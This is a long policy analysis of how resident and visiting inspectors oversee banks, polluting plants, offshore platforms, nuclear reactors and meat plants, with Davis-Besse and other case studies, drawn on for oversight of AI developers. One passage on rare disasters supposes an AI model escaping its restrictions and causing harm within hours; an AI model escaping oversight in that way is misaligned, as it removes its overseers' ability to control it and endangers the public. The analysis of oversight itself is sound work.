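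Banks also sometimes behave well only while someone is watching. *Stressed Banks?*, a study of the ECB's review of bank assets, found that the banks it studied sold risky securities after the ECB announced the review and bought them back after it ended. They did not, however, return to riskier lending. If an inspector never left, a bank would have no obvious moment to buy the securities back, unless it grew used to the inspector.

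### Does being on site produce better judgements?

Most of these studies measure what banks did, but *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) looks at what examiners concluded in 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. It predicts each bank's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the bank's previous rating and financial data. An examiner whose rating differs from the prediction may know something that the data do not show.

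Ratings from on-site examinations were on average 0.027 of a grade further from the prediction than ratings from off-site ones. Both ratings are whole numbers, so this is equivalent to about one more examination in 37 moving by a grade. Ratings from examiners based more than 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction. The on-site effect came mainly from privately held banks, and working on-site made little difference at publicly traded ones.

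These effects are small, and a rating that departs from the prediction is not necessarily better, since a captured examiner's ratings would depart from it too. Unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded an increase in bad loans, which suggests that the examiners were not lenient because they knew something reassuring. Unexpectedly harsh ratings led banks to shrink by 5.9% of assets for each grade.

Supervisors can also change a bank's behaviour without visiting it. Brazil's central bank uses software to find inconsistencies in the credit data that banks report. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines the supervisory actions that followed and finds that banks corrected their reports and lent less to weak borrowers. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2017) examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance.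 Affected banks manipulated their earnings more, and their market value fell by 7% relative to book value. Both studies isolate supervisory attention from physical presence, which makes it harder to attribute all the effects of examiners' visits to their being on site.

### No study isolates a permanent desk

| Study | Mainly measures | What else differed | Resident teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Attention | Office location, experience of staff | None; supervisors visited |
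| Hirtle and colleagues | Attention | Possibly quality of staff | Largest banks drop out |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Distance | Examining team, perhaps its workload | Not separated from other banks |
| Lim and colleagues | Distance | Examining team | Excluded by design |
| Bonfim and colleagues; Passalacqua and colleagues | Temporary inspection | Amount of attention | Not tested |
| Jo and colleagues | Inspection against desk review | Binding orders | Not tested |
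| Beyhaghi and colleagues | Distance; on-site against off-site work | Which banks got which examination | Largest banks leave the data after 2018 |
| Degryse and colleagues; Bisetti | Attention from afar | Nothing to do with presence | Not tested |

Lim and colleagues deliberately excluded banks with in-house examiners, because closing a field office would not move those examiners. The average bank in their sample was 107 km from its regulator's office, and moving an examiner from 107 km to 50 km away may not have the same effect as moving one from across the street into the building. The studies also measure only the net effect of proximity, which combines any gain in information with any increase in capture. That net effect was favourable for examiners who visited banks, but it could be worse for examiners who work inside one bank for five years.

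A proper test would choose some large banks at random and have their resident teams work the same hours from a government office. The pandemic partly approximated this when examinations moved off site. *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, a dissertation by Shin, found that banks far from their supervisor's field office then took more risk than banks near one. This suggests that visits had mattered most where examiners had few other ways to learn about a bank. But the study relies on differences in distance, which don't exist among resident teams because they all work inside their banks.

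### Why the results do not carry over to rare disasters

These studies measure lending, leverage, loan losses and the failure of mostly small institutions. Failures were common enough to study in the 1980s, when about 26% of federally chartered thrifts outside the Dallas district failed. Hirtle and colleagues examined larger banks, where failures were too rare to analyse, so they used volatile earnings and bad loans as substitutes. These are reasonable warning signs for a bank that is slowly going broke, but they may not help predict a sudden disaster with another cause.

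Bank failures also tend to follow visible warning signs. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference summary from Columbia SIPA and the Bank Policy Institute, reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and that stricter supervision closes them sooner and at lower cost to the deposit insurer, though it also tightens credit. An examiner who misses a bad loan in March may catch it in September. At an AI developer, a model that escapes its restrictions might do its damage within hours, without a warning sign comparable to a capital ratio falling for two years beforehand.

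Waiting for better data would not help much either. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of a disaster every year and resident inspectors halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 4,500 years of operation at sites with inspectors and as many at sites without. Ten companies, divided into two groups of five, would take about 900 years to produce that much data. Researchers could count near misses instead, but resident inspectors would probably find more of them, so the count might rise even as the sites became safer.

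## Experiments and budget records on who chooses and pays the inspector

In many countries, a factory chooses and pays its own outside auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has run its pollution audits this way since 1996, when its High Court ordered them to make up for weak government inspection. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the plant controlled neither the choice of auditor nor the payment.

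On paper, the ordinary system had safeguards, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the work. Rotation did not solve the problem, probably because an auditor who had to leave one plant still needed a reputation for leniency to win work at the next.

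The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

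The engineers also rechecked some plants that had kept the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of them over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could cut their emissions that day, which could explain some of the gap. But emissions vary too much for so many plants to land just under the limit by their own efforts.

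Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% for the engineers.

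Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If the drop were the same for every pollutant, organic waste would be about 43 milligrams lower per litre of waste water, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

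Duflo and colleagues changed everything at once, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. In terms of the earlier worked example, random assignment removed the favour a plant could most easily offer, next year's contract, and the repeat visits raised the chance of exposure.

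The auditors in the Gujarat trial were private and visited three times a year. Resident inspectors already have much of what the trial gave those auditors, since a firm can neither pick nor dismiss a government official. Residents mostly lack the surprise rechecks. An NRC manager watches each inspector at work, but the inspector knows that the manager is there. The trial applies more directly to an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator, much as Gujarat textile plants chose and paid their auditors under the old system.

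### Different inspectors, different results

Inspectors can differ in strictness even when the firm does not choose them. Many state-chartered American banks are examined alternately by state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. The rotation does not depend on the bank's condition, so the two agencies' ratings of the same bank can be compared fairly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these alternating examinations from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

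Bank failure records support the tougher examiners, although toughness alone does not make an examiner good. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a bank that its state treated unusually gently was more likely to fail later. Lucca worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is part of one of the federal agencies in the comparison.

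Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. Leniency was more closely connected with local unemployment, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to be strict with a bank when the local economy was weak. Agencies short of money and staff were also more lenient. An inspector can therefore favour a firm out of concern for the local economy, which neither a cooling-off period nor a ban on gifts would prevent.

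Before the alternating system began in the mid-1990s, state and federal agencies both examined these banks in every cycle. Supervision became more lenient when the agencies began taking turns. This fits the earlier suggestion that a second inspector is more useful if they come from another agency, but also implies that the tougher agency needs to be present all the time. Banks reported somewhat better figures as a federal examination approached, so they evidently knew which examiner was stricter.

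Inspectors also differ within a single agency. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, studied more than a thousand NRC inspections to estimate how detection rates varied from one inspector to another. A clean report can mean either a clean plant or an inspector who missed something, so a simple count of violations could rank a badly run plant with an unobservant inspector above a well-run plant with an observant one. Feinstein's statistical models allowed for missed violations and for violations that might last from one inspection to the next. He also used the models to examine whether undetected violations were connected with abnormal events at the plants.

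Sending a second inspector is an obvious remedy when one inspector misses problems. In the Gulf of Mexico, government inspectors fly to oil and gas platforms by helicopter. When bad weather closes part of a district, inspectors who can't reach their own platforms join colleagues flying elsewhere, which makes the size of some teams close to random. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used this weather effect to study 2,008 inspections between 2003 and 2010. An extra inspector led to about 0.25 more orders per inspection to shut down a whole platform, compared with an average of 0.03. Such an order can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day.

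An extra inspector might notice more violations, or might make it easier for inspectors to resist a manager who complains that a citation will cost him his bonus. Noticing more violations should lead to more warnings as well as more shutdowns, but the number of warnings did not detectably rise. This suggests that the extra inspector helped with resisting pressure, but the estimate for warnings is too imprecise to settle which explanation is right.

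In a simpler comparison that did not use the weather, adding a second inspector made no detectable difference, but adding a third did. This casts some doubt on the value of the NRC's second resident, since its residents mostly work in pairs, although a team that visits a platform for a day is a poor guide to two people who share an office for years. Muehlenbachs and colleagues also estimated that accidents fell over the following year, but the fall was not statistically significant, and accidents were too rare for the study to provide much evidence either way.

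An early version of the study, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), is more relevant to the question of residence. When an inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, closed, inspectors who were less familiar with the area's platforms took over some of the work and imposed harsher penalties. This is some of the most direct evidence that familiarity makes inspectors lenient, but it deserves limited weight because a version revised in 2015 dropped this finding from the main results. Even in the early version, the harsher penalties had no significant effect on accidents.

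### Inspectors who leave for the industry

Using about 34,000 careers from a professional networking website, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people left banking regulation for the private sector in places and years with more severe enforcement. This is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, since harsh enforcement would annoy their future employers.

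Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks may value people who have learned complicated rules from the inside, which would give an ambitious examiner a reason to favour complicated rules over lenient ones. They call their test somewhat naive because it uses staff movements totalled across whole states and agencies. An individual examiner could still have been lenient with a bank in return for a job without affecting those totals.

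Their retention figures are more worrying for anyone who wants an experienced inspectorate. About 88% of the people who started at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Some of the fall may not be real, since someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 might not list it on a website decades later. But the most educated staff also left sooner, which fits the view that regulators struggle to keep people banks want.

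Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports researchers' warning that restrictions on later jobs could make this worse. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) during the 2008 crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, according to PBS. Such a ban might be less of a deterrent than it sounds for an examiner who has been resident at one bank, since they could still work at any other bank. It would be a stronger deterrent for an official who has worked at most of the few firms their agency regulates.

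### Who pays in the four industries

In 1906, reformers wanted the meat industry to pay for inspection, and Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have charged packers a fee for each animal. He and President Roosevelt feared that the packers' allies in Congress could underfund inspection if it depended on public money. The packers objected to the fee, and their allies in the House, led by James Wadsworth, replaced it with public funding. The final law set aside $3 million a year.

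Congress moved the cost of federal meat inspection to the packers in 1947 but returned it to the Treasury a year later, under what is now section 695 of title 21 of the US Code. The first Trump administration proposed fees of about $660 million a year, but Congress declined to adopt them.

| | Main source of money | Who sets the budget | Can a firm change regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US meat plants | Taxpayers, about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024; plants pay for overtime | Congress | Sometimes, to a state programme, usually by giving up sales in other states |
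| US nuclear plants | Fees, which cover most of a budget of $944 million in fiscal 2024 | Congress | No |
| National banks | Assessments, more than $1 billion a year | The OCC | Yes, by taking a state charter |
| Australian livestock ships | Largely charges on exporters | The Australian government | No |

Even in the tax-funded system, overtime makes meat inspectors slightly dependent on the plants they inspect. The plant pays the agency, which pays the inspector, but an inspector who relies on overtime pay still depends on the plant's decision to run a Saturday shift. Overtime charges burden small firms most, and in 2021 the government provided $100 million to reduce them for small plants.

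NRC fees differ from a payment to an auditor because Congress decides what the agency may spend. A reactor's annual charge is around $5 million, regardless of what its resident inspectors find. Operators also pay hourly fees, so extra scrutiny costs them more, but it does not change the inspector's salary. The industry can seek lower fees more effectively through Congress, which in 2018 capped the annual charge per reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation.

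Australian exporters cannot choose another regulator, but the agriculture department still loses income when exports fall, unless it raises its charges or the government covers the shortfall.

### Does fee funding cause capture?

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, is the usual example of fees corrupting a regulator. It was the largest institution under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and its collapse in September 2008 was the biggest bank failure in American history. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 Senate subcommittee report, found that the bank paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners repeatedly identified serious problems from 2004 onwards, but the agency took no enforcement action to make the bank fix them until the bank was losing billions.

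The OTS also hindered the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank. The FDIC, which insured the deposits, was more alarmed about the bank than the OTS, which depended on the bank's fees. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the failure would have used up the FDIC's entire insurance fund without a buyer.

This is suggestive, but paying a large share of the bill cannot be the whole explanation. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, runs 21 of the country's roughly 95 power reactors, so it pays more than a fifth of the annual charges on reactors. The NRC therefore depends on Constellation to a degree comparable to the OTS's dependence on Washington Mutual. But Constellation cannot take its reactors to another regulator. If it closed one, the NRC could recover much of the lost income from the remaining operators, within the cap.

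Washington Mutual could have left the OTS by changing its charter, and other banks did move between regulators. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to the OTS in March 2007. Agarwal and colleagues note that JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back again. State agencies advertise their "accessibility" to banks and tend to charge lower supervisory fees. Banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were also related to how lenient its examiners were compared with federal ones. But Agarwal and colleagues found few charter changes among the banks they followed, and these changes were unrelated to whether the current examiner was state or federal.

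The OCC has the same incentive to keep its customers. American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest* notes that the OCC is the only one of the four federal banking agencies funded almost entirely by examination fees. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, argues that the OCC has undercut stricter state rules to attract large banks and their fees. Congress limited this kind of competition in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by abolishing the OTS and restricting charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders, but a bank in good standing can still change its charter and leave the OCC.

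The comparison of state and federal examiners is harder to interpret. Most state banking departments are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not depend on examination fees, so the leniency of state examiners could partly reflect who pays them. But the study also found that agencies with less money were more lenient, and fees can increase an agency's funding. The OCC's independent income also lets it pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, which helps it keep staff whom banks are trying to hire.

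Regulators can also be captured when they don't depend on industry fees. The agency that inspected offshore platforms before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster ran largely on public money. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite an internal government investigation which found that companies had offered the agency's inspectors gifts and jobs. One inspector was negotiating for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms.

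The case against fee funding is therefore strongest where a firm can choose which regulator to pay, as in Gujarat and in American banking. It is much weaker where the firm must pay and cannot switch regulators, as would be the case if a levy on AI developers funded a single national regulator.

### Shutdowns and cuts

Publicly funded inspectors depend on Congress for their pay instead. Meat inspectors worked without pay during the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19 and the 43-day shutdown of 2025, and received their wages afterwards. An inspector who has missed two pay cheques has more reason to accept a favour, although nobody has shown that inspections suffered for that reason.

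Charging the industry does not protect an agency from a government shutdown if Congress still controls its spending. During the October 2013 shutdown, the NRC used up its money from earlier years and sent most of its staff home, even though plant operators were paying for its work. The resident inspectors stayed at their plants. The OCC stayed open because it can spend the fees it collects from banks without an annual vote by Congress.

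Slaughter has to stop when meat inspectors are absent, which gives the meat industry a reason to protect their funding. In 2013, automatic budget cuts threatened to put every meat inspector on unpaid leave for days at a time. The industry lobbied to keep them at work, and Congress provided $55 million to do so. A reactor can keep running without its NRC resident inspector, so the nuclear industry has less reason to defend the inspection budget, and the fees it pays give it some reason to want that budget smaller.

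## Nuclear inquiries: what inspectors at the plant saw and missed

Reactor accidents are too rare for statistics to show whether resident inspectors prevent them, so the best evidence comes from inquiries into individual plants. Inquiries follow failures, not the faults that inspectors got fixed, so they make inspection look worse than it is. But they do show which step of oversight failed. For oversight to work, an inspector has to see a fault, understand it and report it, and then someone with authority has to act.

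### A hole in the reactor lid

The water that cools the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but also eats into ordinary steel. The lid of the reactor vessel is more than six inches of this steel over a thin stainless lining. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and guide the control rods. By 2001, operators of similar reactors had found cracks in their nozzles.

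On 5 March 2002, staff at the plant were investigating why a nozzle had tipped sideways during a repair when they found a cavity in the six and a half inches of steel that should have held it in place. The cavity measured 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way down to the stainless steel lining. Only this lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

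Acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had probably been dissolving the reactor's lid for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from September 2002, lists the signs. Leakage that nobody could trace rose from under 0.1 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. Most of the rise came from a pipework change, but after the company reversed it in May 1999, leakage stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. Boric acid also clogged the air coolers around the reactor, which staff cleaned 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002.

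The clearest clue came from the filters on the radiation monitors. Staff normally changed them once a month, but now some lasted only a day. In May 1999 the filters began to collect reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, which meant that steel was rusting somewhere inside the building.

FirstEnergy, the owner, mostly treated the symptoms. It brought in four portable air-filtering units to catch the dust and repeatedly deferred, at least eleven times, a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Its staff blamed leaking joints above the lid, though they had checked those joints in 1999 and found no leaks. FirstEnergy later told the NRC that it had recognised each problem but not their "collective significance", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

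### What the residents knew

The resident inspectors knew about most of these signs. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed matters related to the leak, and the residents' supervisor in the regional office recorded the symptoms in his logbook for about three years. The NRC task force concluded that by the refuelling shutdown of spring 2000, the residents had most, if not all, of the information needed to work out that nozzles were leaking.

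The evidence about the leak supports the theory that inspectors on site learn more. The region's senior managers knew much less about it than the inspectors at the plant did, although the supervisor said he usually raised such matters at their daily meeting. A visiting inspector watched tests of a weld on the lid in the same week that plant staff filmed heavy deposits there, but did not recall seeing any.

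The residents did not understand what they had seen. The leak was below the legal limit, and the company always had a plausible explanation. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion. Many people at the NRC and in the industry assumed the acid would dry on the hot lid and do little harm. Tests had shown that wet acid from a leaking nozzle could remove about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew the results.

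Inspectors had a better chance in April 2000, when plant staff reported about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits on the lid, up to an inch and a half thick, and attached photographs. The senior resident inspector knew the lid had boric acid on it, but he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, but not a large amount, and was not sure which of the plant's reports he had read. GAO reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid that a resident inspector saw during the shutdown.

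The senior resident had investigated acid damage to another valve the year before and thought well of the plant's corrosion programme, so he trusted the staff to deal with the lid instead of checking it himself. This resembles cultural capture, but overwork and ignorance could explain it just as well. The plant had only one resident inspector for about a year, until October 1999. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting Davis-Besse in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. The NRC's managers considered the plant a good performer and sent their staff to plants that worried them more.

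Senior managers are supposed to visit each site partly to make sure that resident inspectors remain objective, but none from the division responsible for Davis-Besse went there between July 1999 and February 2002.

Other parts of the NRC missed what the residents could have told them. In November 1999, headquarters relaxed the plant's requirements for the radiation monitors that kept clogging. The official handling the request did not know about the problem, although NRC instructions called for him to consult the residents. In 2001, a team reviewing the plant's handling of faults saw only a one-line summary of the red-brown deposits and did not look further.

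The main failure was therefore one of understanding, and a failure to report in April 2000 made it worse. Managers who had heard about the leak also never told anyone to investigate it. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, notes that the NRC, in its reply to a later inquiry, described its own work during that shutdown as an institutional failure.

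### The order that the NRC never issued

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the twelve reactors most likely to have cracked nozzles to inspect them by 31 December. Hubert Bell, the agency's Inspector General, reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that by November ten had complied or agreed to, and another had received a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which operated the remaining reactor, wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March.

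NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse. On 16 November the director of the reactor office sent the order to superiors, writing in a memorandum that safety could not be assured without the inspections. The commission received the order five days later. FirstEnergy's president told the director that shutting down before February would have a significant impact, partly because replacement fuel would not be available.

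Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft, and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and take other precautions.

The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted on whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The three dissenters told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. The NRC accepted the February date but did not provide a written justification until a year later.

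The Inspector General concluded that the delay came largely from a wish to spare the company money. The commission rejected this, and in NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) its chairman, Richard Meserve, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the NRC's request had always let companies argue for a later date, and that the staff had found no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner.

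The commission was right that the staff correctly judged the risk of a cracked nozzle breaking loose. But according to the NRC task force, the staff did not consider whether a leak might be corroding the lid. At a corrosion rate of four inches a year, the lid could have lost another half an inch of steel during the 47-day delay. The resident inspectors knew about the rusty dust in the filters, which was evidence of that corrosion. The Inspector General's account of the meeting mentions technical experts, managers and lawyers but no resident inspector, although nobody kept a list of who attended.

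FirstEnergy had also withheld some of what it knew. NRC staff recalled seeing still pictures of clean nozzles, but not the video of heavy red-brown deposits near the centre of the lid.

The December deadline was hard to defend because the staff had chosen it for convenience. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December, the staff had no good answer. A regulator that wants to enforce a deadline should probably prepare its answer to that question before announcing the date.

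### Millstone

The problem at the Millstone plant in Connecticut was a routine practice, unlike the change whose meaning the residents missed at Davis-Besse. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the plant, realised that workers at its oldest reactor were moving all the fuel into a storage pool at each refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. The workers also sometimes started moving the fuel before it had cooled for as long as the rules required.

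Galatis pressed his managers for about two years before he went to the NRC, and in August 1995 he petitioned the agency to act. In December, the NRC's Inspector General reported that agency staff had known about the practice but had not checked it against the plant's licence. *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three reactors were shut. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the third never reopened.

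The inspectors saw the fuel being moved but did not realize that this broke the rules, and the agency was then slow to act on Galatis's complaint. A practice that began before an inspector arrived can look normal, and a longer posting may make it seem even more so. Galatis noticed the violation because he compared what workers did with what the safety documents allowed, which an inspector can do from a desk anywhere.

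### Fukushima Daiichi

Japan also posted government inspectors to its nuclear plants, and inspectors from the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency were at Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami hit on 11 March 2011. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the last of them left early the next morning for an emergency centre about five kilometres away. Four returned on 13 March with orders to watch the attempts to cool the reactors. They relied mainly on data from the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and left again on 14 March after an explosion at reactor 3, while TEPCO's emergency team stayed.

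Their departure left the government without its own observers when it most needed them, so the inspectors could not see what was happening at the plant during the accident and therefore could not report it. It is hard to blame the inspectors much for leaving a site where radiation was rising and buildings were exploding. A government that expects its inspectors to stay through an emergency has to give them protection, working telephones and a clear job beforehand.

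Better inspectors at the plant would probably not have prevented the accident. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, well above the plant's defences, but it failed to act on the risk and gave the agency that figure only four days before the disaster. An inspector walking around the reactors would not have found the risk, because it was recorded in the company's calculations.

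### Faults that residents caught

The residents at Davis-Besse also caught some faults. In December 1998 plant staff found a leaking valve and planned to repair it without removing the insulation to look for acid damage. An NRC inspector questioned this plan, so the staff removed the insulation and found a second leak, which ran around three-quarters of the valve's seal. The summary of the NRC's inspection report praised the company's efforts and left out the inspector's part. Official records may therefore understate what residents achieve, because a fix prompted by an inspector's question can look like the company's own success.

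In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not ready for a severe flood. The owner disputed the finding but strengthened the plant's flood defences, and in June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant. The case is good evidence for inspection but weaker evidence for keeping inspectors on site, since a visiting specialist could have found the same weakness.

The task force's criticisms of Davis-Besse also reflect some credit on the resident programme, because they show that the residents had gathered the right information. Its recommendations would have given residents more support through training in corrosion, minimum staffing levels and more visits from managers. The NRC's senior managers endorsed 49 of the 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

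### Inspection by risk after 2000

In April 2000, the month of the missed deposits, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. Every plant now gets a standard set of inspections. Inspectors grade their findings by risk, starting with green for very low significance, and companies report measurements such as leakage. Plants with worse results get extra inspections. The new process dropped the optional inspections that regional offices could order under the old system when they suspected a problem.

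Under the new system, a leak of more than half the legal limit prompts an extra inspection. That would have helped at Davis-Besse in 1999, when the plant's leak exceeded that level. But the leakage then fell well below the threshold and stayed there while the acid kept dissolving the lid.

Grading by risk also narrowed what some inspectors thought they should check. One resident at Davis-Besse told the task force that the clogged filters and the reactor lid were outside the scope of the new inspections, but the task force disagreed. In September 2001 the NRC cancelled its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes because inspectors rarely used it, having applied it at only 15 reactors in ten years. Under an older procedure, inspectors were supposed to look out for rust and boric acid on their way to and from a job, but its replacement omitted this instruction.

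Grading faults one at a time works best when a single fault is serious. At Davis-Besse the signs looked minor individually and were alarming only as a pattern. The NRC's current rule against tracking trends in minor issues could make such a pattern harder to spot, although NRC slides on the latest revision still include a trend review every six months.

### Vacancies and inexperience

The senior resident inspector at Davis-Besse and the resident who later joined him both arrived before they had qualified as reactor inspectors, and until they qualified they could inspect only some areas. Regional managers told the task force that they had sometimes placed unqualified people at sites to avoid longer vacancies.

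Even a full team may spend little time near the reactor. The Davis-Besse residents entered the containment building seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. Residents at one comparison site went in 16 times during a refuelling, and those at another went in only four times in a year.

The NRC still has difficulty filling resident posts. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, calls on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs as it prepares for many more applications to license advanced reactors. The NRC says the commission has told staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work as its focus shifts away from oversight. New reactors may draw attention away from existing ones in the next few years, much as troubled plants drew it away from Davis-Besse in the late 1990s.

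### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor oversight, according to an NRC staff paper. The agency already had a similar goal in 2001, and its reactor director later cited that goal when explaining to the Inspector General's investigators why staff should consider a company's costs. Besides cutting routine inspection, the commission reduced security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports.

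The residents' extra work will include helping with engineering inspections and filling gaps elsewhere in the programme, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). This makes some use of their knowledge of the plant but leaves them less time to follow up anything odd.

In Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the cuts reflect the industry's strong safety performance and let inspectors concentrate on what matters most. The NRC says that plants have improved since 2000, and Morgan Lewis notes that inspectors had found few problems using the abandoned procedures. These arguments are reasonable, since inspectors could better use the time they spend on inspections that never reveal a problem. But inspectors may also find little because companies prepare for the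 inspections.

Critics worry more about independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the end of the NRC-run mock attacks that tested each plant's guards every three years. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its changes on safety and independent oversight.

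Davis-Besse is a reason not to rely too much on good performance, because the plant's reputation was one reason the NRC inspected it so little. The task force also criticised a gap of about two and a half years between reviews of how the plant handled its faults. The commission has now decided that a team of two inspectors, instead of four, should carry out that review every three years.

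## Meat plant inquiries: outbreaks and cruelty with inspectors present

Unlike the NRC's residents, inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) can stop work themselves. Two American meat plants still had serious failures like the one at Davis-Besse, which suggests that lack of authority is not the main weakness of resident inspection. Inspectors at one plant recorded none of the cruelty there, while those at the other repeatedly recorded filth.

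### Hallmark/Westland

The Hallmark/Westland plant in Chino, California, mostly slaughtered worn-out dairy cows and supplied beef for school lunches. In autumn 2007 an undercover investigator from the Humane Society of the United States filmed workers shocking cows, spraying them with high-pressure hoses and ramming them with a forklift to get them on their feet. The society released the video on 30 January 2008. Within three weeks the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, about two years' production and the largest American meat recall up to that point.

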